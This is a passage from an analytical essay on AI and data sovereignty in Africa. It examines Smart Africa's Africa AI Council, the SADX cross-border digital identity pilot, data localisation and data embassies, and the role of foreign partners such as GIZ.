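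India has put much more emphasis on computing power. Its national AI programme began with 10,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work, and grew to 38,000, according to the MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which puts the figure for Africa at 2,000. The two populations are roughly the same size. The Indian government mostly subsidises time on privately owned chips instead of buying its own, so start-ups and researchers can rent them cheaply. It also backs domestic models. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build one and gave it access to about 4,000 GPUs.

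A similar scheme in Africa would help the Dakar start-up more than a warning about foreign servers, because it would make running a downloaded model affordable. But it would be harder to organise than India's, because India has a single national budget, while Smart Africa has more than 40 member governments and cannot tax anyone. Koné said that no African nation could build an AI system alone and that they should pool resources, but pooling would mean asking one country's taxpayers to pay for chips in another.

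India is also exposed to American export policy because it relies on American-designed chips. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped exports of these chips to most countries, including India, but it dropped the rule in May before companies had to comply. Still, chips that have already arrived keep working after a policy change, which is an advantage over relying on an API.

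India is now offering its experience to African governments. In February 2026 it joined Kenya and Italy in a partnership to design and deploy "sovereign" AI systems across Africa (TechArena, 2026). The Indian partner is the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit. Two of the three countries are not African, so the partnership's value for sovereignty will depend on who can maintain the systems once the project ends.

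### The Africa AI Council

Koné's institutional answer is the Africa AI Council, which he described in May 2025 as a task force under Africa's technology ministers (Benamara, 2025, *Lacina Koné on AI, Connectivity and why Africa must lead itself*). At the forum he gave the council five concerns. One was whether African countries together had enough compute to train models on their own data. Another was datasets, and he claimed that Africa was the "number one frontier" for data to train AI. This is doubtful if he meant data that exists now, because people who are offline leave few digital records, but it makes sense if he meant data that nobody has yet collected.

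The third concern was algorithms, by which he mainly meant cultural bias. On governance, Smart Africa was comparing 18 or 19 national AI strategies (he gave both numbers) with each other and with UN and African Union recommendations. He wanted policies that "fit together", not identical ones. The last concern was the market. He pointed out that OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are all private companies, and said African governments should therefore create good conditions for their own private developers.

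When Smart Africa's steering committee endorsed the council earlier in 2025, the official list had skills where Koné later put algorithms, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*. By November there were six themes: infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance. It is odd that cultural bias, Koné's opening concern in June, was not one of them, though the people working on data or governance could still take it up.

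Smart Africa had planned to present the council's 15 members at an AI summit in April 2025, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. It named them in November, after more than 400 people had applied. allAfrica lists seven ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe, and eight "independent members":

- Akua Gyekye, Microsoft
- Alex Okosi, Google
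- Yasser Shaker, Orange
- Paulin Basinga, Gates Foundation
- Karim Beguir, InstaDeep, an AI company
- Chenai Chair, Masakhane African Languages Hub
- Vukosi Marivate, University of Pretoria and the start-up Lelapa AI
- Walid Naffati, Tunisie Haut Débit, a technology news site

"Independent" here seems to mean only that they are not ministers. When Smart Africa named the council, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, one of the two companies mentioned in Koné's warning. Microsoft, Google and Orange also took part in deals announced at the same summit, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025).

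These links do not show that anyone has given bad advice, and people who run technology companies know things about costs and failed projects that ministers often don't. But two of the council's members work for companies that sell American cloud services, so they would have a conflict of interest if the council discussed whether governments should move their records off those services. It would be sensible for members to publish their interests and sit out decisions about their employers' products.

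The council can only make recommendations, and so far Smart Africa has announced more about the council's organisation than its results. The council first met in person in Barcelona in March 2026. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026) mentions progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships only in general terms. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched a group of outside experts to help the council's six working groups with short projects, each on a single question. The announcement gave no dates for the first projects, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). None of the six groups has safety as its theme, although Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* urges the council to convene a temporary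 group on it.

The most concrete project under the council is the five-country pilot with MeetKai. Its stated aim is to let African nations keep control of their data, models and deployment, according to Benamara (2026), in *Smart Africa and MeetKai Launch Five-Country Sovereign AI Pilot at MWC2026*. MeetKai's system can run on local machines, which would keep citizens' data off foreign clouds. But MeetKai is based in Los Angeles, and after June 2026 any government in the pilot should ask what happens if the US government restricts the company's exports. Governments in the pilot will be in a much stronger position if their contracts let them keep the model's weights and run them without MeetKai's help.

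### Neema Iyer and the question of who benefits

Another speaker on the June panel, Neema Iyer, was worried about what African governments themselves might do with AI. Iyer, who founded Pollicy, a civil-society organisation in Uganda, said that AI was already undermining governance in Africa through automated disinformation and surveillance, and warned against the "quiet import" of excessive surveillance and predictive tools. Iyer wanted people to ask who was paying for each system, who would benefit and who might be harmed. Iyer also wanted civil-society groups to have a role in procurement, and governments to be required to assess a system's effects on the public before deploying it and while using it.

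This is a serious problem for any argument that local control protects people. Some women who call the Dakar advice line will ask about ending a pregnancy, which is almost always illegal in Senegal. For them, a server that local police can easily access could be more dangerous than one in Dublin. Running the model in Senegal would keep their words from OpenAI, but a prosecutor could still obtain them. The start-up could protect callers better by not recording names and by deleting transcripts it no longer needs. The kind of assessment Iyer proposed ought to identify the risk before the service opens.

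Koné spoke of preserving human and digital rights, and said that Africa wanted a "user-centric" approach rather than systems led by private companies or controlled by governments. He did not explain how users would get a say. None of the Africa AI Council's 15 members was appointed from a human-rights, consumer or labour organisation. In October 2026 a separate body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, set out to advise governments on public participation, data ownership and AI's risks to democracy, according to Njaaga in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* Its advice will be most useful if governments ask for it before signing contracts.

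## The 2026 case for sovereignty shared across a continent

In his 2026 interview with GIZ, Koné argued that African countries can become digitally sovereign only together. In his view, a country without meaningful control over its data does not control its own development, and no African state can gain that control alone because each market is too small and advanced infrastructure costs too much. He said governments must therefore pool their markets, infrastructure and rules. He wants them to create a single digital market by 2030, in which a digital identity from one country would work in another, national systems would exchange data securely, and companies could do business across the continent.

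The claim about development is too strong. Kenyans adopted mobile money while M-Pesa's servers were in Germany, and a government can control all its data and still have no money for clinics. Koné is more convincing when he says that relying on a few foreign suppliers is dangerous in uncertain times, as users of Anthropic's most advanced models found in June 2026.

Whether a country can manage alone depends on what it wants to control. Estonia, with about 1.3 million people, runs its own digital identity system, and Benin built a national data-exchange system with Estonian help; neither needed a continental market. Training a leading AI model is far more expensive, and Koné's point about cost is hard to dispute in that case. Pooling also works well for costs that barely rise with the number of people who benefit, such as the cost of writing compatible rules. But he goes too far in saying that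 with 1.1 billion people "the equation changes entirely". Africa's economy is about the size of France's, so there would be far less money to spend in even a complete single market than in the American or Chinese one.

### What is running and what is promised

Smart Africa has worked on rules for longer than on the technology to connect countries. It played a modest part in the AU Data Policy Framework, the African Union's guidance on national data policy, which ministers endorsed in February 2022 and the AU published that July. Two of the 24 people the African Union thanks for their contributions worked for Smart Africa. GIZ and the think tank Research ICT Africa gave money and technical support. The framework's non-binding recommendations include letting data flow across the continent, setting up independent data-protection authorities, and classifying data so that medical records and rainfall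 figures can come under different rules.

Smart Africa and GIZ also help governments write national data strategies that fit the framework, under an agreement reported in *Smart Africa and BMZ-GIZ Forge Partnership to Drive Africa's Digital Transformation* (Benamara, 2024). Senegal has launched such a strategy, with 59 measures.

Two newer projects are supposed to turn compatible rules into working services. The Smart Africa Trust Alliance, launched in 2023, is a group of governments that agree on common standards for digital identity and data exchange. The Smart Africa Data Exchange (SADX) is the platform that connects their national systems. *Creating Foundations for Africa's Digital Future*, a white paper by Smart Africa staff with a preface by Koné, reports that 14 countries had signed the alliance's declaration by December 2024 (Oyini Mbouna, Twagirayezu et al., 2024).

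Benin, Ghana and Rwanda are testing SADX. Smart Africa signed an agreement with Ascend Digital Solutions to run the pilot, according to TechAfrica News' *Smart Africa Partners Ascend Digital Solutions to Pilot Cross-Border Data Exchange Platform* (2025). By October 2026 the three countries had established "initial connectivity" to the platform, according to Xinhua's *Benin, Ghana, Rwanda advance cross-border digital ID pilot* (2026). They were still preparing to test identity checks on travellers, as Macdonald (2026) reported in *Smart Africa moves cross-border digital ID interoperability toward live testing*. The pilot had shown that three governments were willing to connect their systems, but Koné went beyond the evidence when he told GIZ that it had already shown a single market to be technically and politically achievable.

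He also said that 18 more countries were joining, but did not name them. Many may have already backed the alliance, since Smart Africa's *From Fragmentation to Trust* (2025) reports that ministers from 16 countries had endorsed it by May 2025. Connecting is harder than signing a declaration, because a country needs a reliable identity register, a law that permits the exchange and people to keep the system running.

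Koné called the 2030 target "entirely realistic". When the interviewer objected that three countries out of more than 50 were not many, he answered that regional blocs such as the East African Community and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) would integrate first and then link up. That order is sensible, and the pilot already includes members of both blocs. But blocs can shrink, as ECOWAS did when Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left in January 2025.

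Anna Sophie Herken, the GIZ managing director who joined Koné in the interview, pointed to Europe, where every EU country must offer a cross-border digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The comparison is less encouraging than she suggested, because the EU passed its first law on the subject in 2014 and has courts that can enforce such laws. A few useful services linking perhaps a dozen African countries by 2030 would be a good result, though well short of a single market.

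### A traveller arrives in Kigali

Suppose a nurse from Benin flies to Kigali and puts her national identity card on an automated gate. The gate reads the card number and photographs her face. Rwanda's border system sends an encrypted query through SADX to Benin's identity register. Benin's system confirms that the query came from an authorised Rwandan agency, looks up the card and sends an answer. Benin keeps its register, and there is no continental database.

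Very little data has to cross the border. Rwanda sends the card number to Benin, which only has to reply "valid" or "not valid". But one of the two systems also has to compare the nurse's face with her official photograph. Rwanda could send the new picture to Benin, or Benin could send the stored one to Rwanda, which would then hold a copy of part of a foreign biometric record. Alternatively, the card's chip could carry the photograph with Benin's digital signature, and the gate could compare the two without sending any picture abroad. Electronic passports already work this way. Oyini Mbouna and colleagues promise that the alliance "does not centralize or collect data", but they do not specify which method it will use.

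Agreeing on the rules is harder than sending the message. Rwanda must legally accept a Beninese card as proof of identity, and both countries must permit the exchange, limit its use and decide how long to keep the records. They also need to agree on how carefully an office checks people before issuing a card, because Rwanda will be relying on cards from even the least careful office in Benin. If the system wrongly rejects the nurse at midnight, someone must have the authority to correct the error. A correct answer establishes only who she is, and Rwanda still decides whether to let her in.

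The white paper proposed checks at "land borders between Ghana and Benin", but the two countries do not share a border because Togo lies between them. Togo has signed the alliance's declaration but is not in the pilot, so a trader driving from Accra to Cotonou would still cross two borders where at least one side was not connected.

When Koné announced the connection in October 2026, he said that "integration does not mean surrendering sovereignty". That is true of the registers, but once Rwanda relies on Benin's cards, Benin cannot loosen its registration rules or change its technical format without causing problems for Rwanda. Each government gives up some freedom to set rules alone in return for having its cards accepted abroad. This is probably a good bargain, and Koné's case would be stronger if he described it as one.

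### Keeping data in Africa while letting it move

Sending the nurse's card number from Kigali to Cotonou is compatible with Koné's demand that African data stay in Africa, as long as "in Africa" means anywhere on the continent. But many governments want data kept within their own borders. Rwanda, where Smart Africa has its headquarters, passed a law in 2021 that requires organisations to store personal data in Rwanda unless the regulator authorises them to store it abroad. Nigeria's 2013 local-content guidelines required telecom companies to keep subscriber data in the country. A short query and reply might be lawful under such rules, but a shared regional database of patient records would be much harder to set up.

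The AU framework is closer to Koné's 2026 position than to his April 2025 slogan. King'ori, Quee and Dorwart explain in *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* that the framework supports data sovereignty but cautions against broad localisation. Under the framework, a government that wants to keep data at home should do so only for specific categories, after weighing the possible harm to human rights, and should not use security as an excuse for protectionism.

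*Cross-border data flows in Africa* (Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, 2024), a study of Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique, helps explain why governments that endorsed this advice do not follow it. The study found that domestic economic and security interests often came before continental plans, and that government agencies had competing mandates. The AU's instruments were often too vague to put into practice, and countries faced no serious consequences for ignoring them. There was also little demand for cross-border data, so ministers faced little pressure from users.

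Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa put more weight on distrust. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders* (2024) records Quaye telling a forum in December 2024 that Smart Africa had toured its member countries and found that governments suspected companies of harvesting data for their own benefit. Each government therefore wanted its own data centre, and many of the centres were barely used. Smart Africa's answer was to run shared cloud software across centres in four countries. This would make better use of existing buildings, but a government that doesn't trust a neighbour's data centre with its records may not trust a shared cloud either.

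Trade law could put more pressure on governments than the AU framework does. The African Continental Free Trade Area's (AfCFTA) Digital Trade Protocol and its annex on data transfers set a general duty to allow transfers for digital trade, with exceptions for public policy and essential security, according to *Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa* (Abdulquadir, 2026). After comparing Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, Abdulquadir concludes that their rules differ mainly because their regulators differ in capacity, methods and timing, not because the laws are deeply incompatible.

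That is more hopeful than what Musoni and colleagues found, though both could be right. A regulator that is only short of staff can catch up, but a government that wants to keep data in the country for political reasons can cite the security exception, which someone would then have to challenge. The duty also binds only countries that ratify the protocol. Because it concerns trade, it would help a Kigali bank opening an account for a Beninese customer more than it would help the border police.

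Classifying data would settle many of the easier cases. Vincent Olatunji, Nigeria's data-protection commissioner, told the December 2024 forum that full localisation was impractical and that governments should decide category by category. Weather records could cross borders freely, for example, while intelligence files stayed in the country. But an AU official at the same forum said the common classification system was still in preparation, almost three years after ministers had endorsed the idea.

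Koné has mentioned "data embassies" like Estonia's in Luxembourg for records that a state must control but cannot afford to host well. In March 2026 he named them among the innovations Africa needs to secure its digital sovereignty, according to Biometric Update's *Smart Africa partners to strengthen digital governance, innovation across Africa*. Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* (2026) reports that African ministers and technology executives discussed them in Tangier the following month as a way for small economies to avoid the cost of building alone. Comoros, for example, could keep a copy of its civil register in Kigali under Comorian law, protected by a treaty with Rwanda.

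The treaty is essential because the Vienna Convention of 1961, which protects embassies, was not written with servers in mind. *Beyond Borders* (2025), a position paper on adapting the model to Africa, warns that the continent's data-protection laws are inconsistent and that more than ten countries have none. Estonia chose a rich, stable host. A treaty would help Comoros little if the power failed, or if the host government fell and its successor ignored the agreement, so Comoros would need another copy of its data elsewhere.

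The mobile operator MTN uses the term "data embassy" differently, for planned zones inside its data centres in Nigeria and South Africa where neighbouring countries would control access and governance, according to Fierce Network's *Could 'data embassies' solve the AI sovereignty problem*. This could be cheaper and quicker than building a national centre. But unless the host government signs a treaty, police in Lagos, for example, could still demand the data with a Nigerian court order, however well protected the servers are.

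### Several partners, and GIZ among them

Koné told GIZ that Africa was "not looking for a single patron" and wanted a range of partners who would invest jointly and share in governance. GIZ, one of these partners, has a project with Smart Africa that runs from June 2024 to May 2027. The German development ministry commissioned the project, which includes support for Smart Africa's organisational development. A GIZ factsheet promotes the "privileged access to decision-makers" gained from the relationship and describes Germany as contributing directly to digital policy frameworks. According to GIZ's *Accelerating Africa's digital economy*, GIZ coordinates the project from Smart Africa's headquarters and aims to expand investment opportunities for European companies.

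Koné was unlikely to discuss the drawbacks of European help in an interview published by a funder, with one of its directors taking part. The arrangement was not improper, and the interviewer did press him on the size of the pilot and the lack of electricity.

Herken said that African partners could use European supercomputers through an EU programme called AI Factories. Nobody mentioned that this would mean training models outside Africa, which Koné had warned against in June 2025. The offer might still be well worth taking if start-ups could keep the finished models.

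Europe is also supplying some of the rules. Smart Africa lists eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity, among the foundations of its trust alliance, and the white paper expresses hope that similar rules will one day let Africans use their digital identities and signatures in Europe. That would be useful to a Ghanaian exporter signing a contract in Hamburg. However, the EU can change eIDAS without asking any African government, and African countries that follow it will then have to choose between adapting and losing the benefit. The AU framework treats it as a problem that African states have largely been "standard takers", and following eIDAS would continue that pattern, though perhaps on favourable terms.

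*Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026), published by Oxford's School of Global and Area Studies, raises a deeper objection. Jili, who teaches at Georgetown University, found through research in Kenya that projects meant to strengthen national control still relied on foreign infrastructure, money and expertise, and could deepen the dependence they were supposed to reduce. Training programmes, for example, brought foreign technology companies into public institutions and prepared Kenyans for the less valuable jobs in the industry.

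Jili also describes how different foreign powers dominate different parts of Africa's digital economy. Chinese companies build much of the infrastructure and sell most of the phones, American companies control most of the software, and the EU has the greatest influence on formal rules. This is a serious problem for Koné's idea of many partners with none in charge, because having several partners protects a country only if each can replace what another provides. Kenya could have excellent relations with all three and still have no alternative if Google restricted Android, because a Chinese mobile mast cannot replace an operating system.

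Senegal's experience fits Jili's account. In 2021 its president ordered the government to move state data to a new national data centre near Dakar, which Senegal had built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. The centre gave Senegal more control over where its records were kept, but it also added another foreign creditor and supplier. Senegal was not necessarily worse off than with its data in Europe. Jili's essay is better at identifying the dependence than at comparing the alternatives. A government with trained engineers and a working data centre can usually negotiate from a stronger position than one with neither.

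Gagliardone (2026), in *Flows Before Borders*, offers a different idea of sovereignty. Drawing on the philosopher Achille Mbembe, Gagliardone argues that networks and crossroads mattered more than borders in precolonial Africa and that digital policy could revive this "networked sovereignty". The modern example is One Network, which the mobile company Celtel launched in 2007. Customers could travel between several countries in East and Central Africa without changing SIM cards or paying roaming charges, ten years before the EU did something similar. Gagliardone attributes its end to political fragmentation and corporate greed, so the example also shows how easily such arrangements can fail.

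Gagliardone also argues, more practically, that governments should first decide which data they need and why. In its 2021 draft data policy, South Africa declared that it owned data generated in the country. In the final version, three years later, it praised the free flow of data. Gagliardone accepts that corporate lobbying may explain the change but thinks the draft was already mistaken, because data is valuable to those with the capacity to use it. If South Africa withheld all its data, the big technology companies would hardly notice. Several African countries could, however, pool crop or health data for a particular purpose and produce something that none of them could make alone.

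Koné's plan for a single market has much in common with this, but it starts with a general platform for exchanging data, which would first be used for identity checks. Those checks would be useful early on because many later services will depend on them. But if Musoni and colleagues are right that demand is low, a shared collection of crop-disease photographs that farmers are waiting to use might do more to persuade governments than a connection with few users.

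### Protection from one's own government

The white paper describes data sovereignty as letting individuals control which data they protect and which they share. But the alliance's supervisory committee consists of technology ministers and selected chief executives, with no seats reserved for data-protection authorities or civil-society groups.

The identity check could put a traveller in danger from his own government, even when that government keeps full control of his data. If a Rwandan journalist flies to Accra and Ghana's gate sends a query to Rwanda's register, the Rwandan government learns where he is and when he arrived, even if the reply is a single word. In 2023 Human Rights Watch accused Rwanda of a campaign against critics abroad that included kidnappings and killings, which the government rejected.

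A passport gate can normally check the signature on a passport's chip without telling the country that issued the passport. SADX could use the same method for identity cards. To catch stolen cards, each country could regularly send the others a list of cancelled numbers, and the gate could check the list locally. Governments would get nearly all the security they want without receiving a record of their citizens' movements.

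Good design will not prevent every abuse. Liang (2026), in *Digital public infrastructure reshaping state-citizen relations in Africa, report warns*, describes concerns that expanding digital identity systems could harm human rights and exclude people. The risk of exclusion is large because nearly 500 million Africans lack a legal identity, according to the white paper. If banks and clinics start to require a digital identity, people without one could lose services they can use now.

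Courts and regulators can protect people from some of this. In October 2021 Kenya's High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by rolling out a new identity card without first assessing the risks to people's data. Kenya already controlled the system, but its citizens still needed a data-protection law and a court willing to apply it against the state.

Smart Africa cannot create courts or pass laws, but it can decide whom to connect. The white paper already provides for certification and regular audits of systems that join the alliance. The AU framework recommends that every country have an independent, properly funded data-protection authority, and Smart Africa could make this a condition of joining. It might then announce fewer than 18 new members, but the governments left out would have a reason to set up such an authority.
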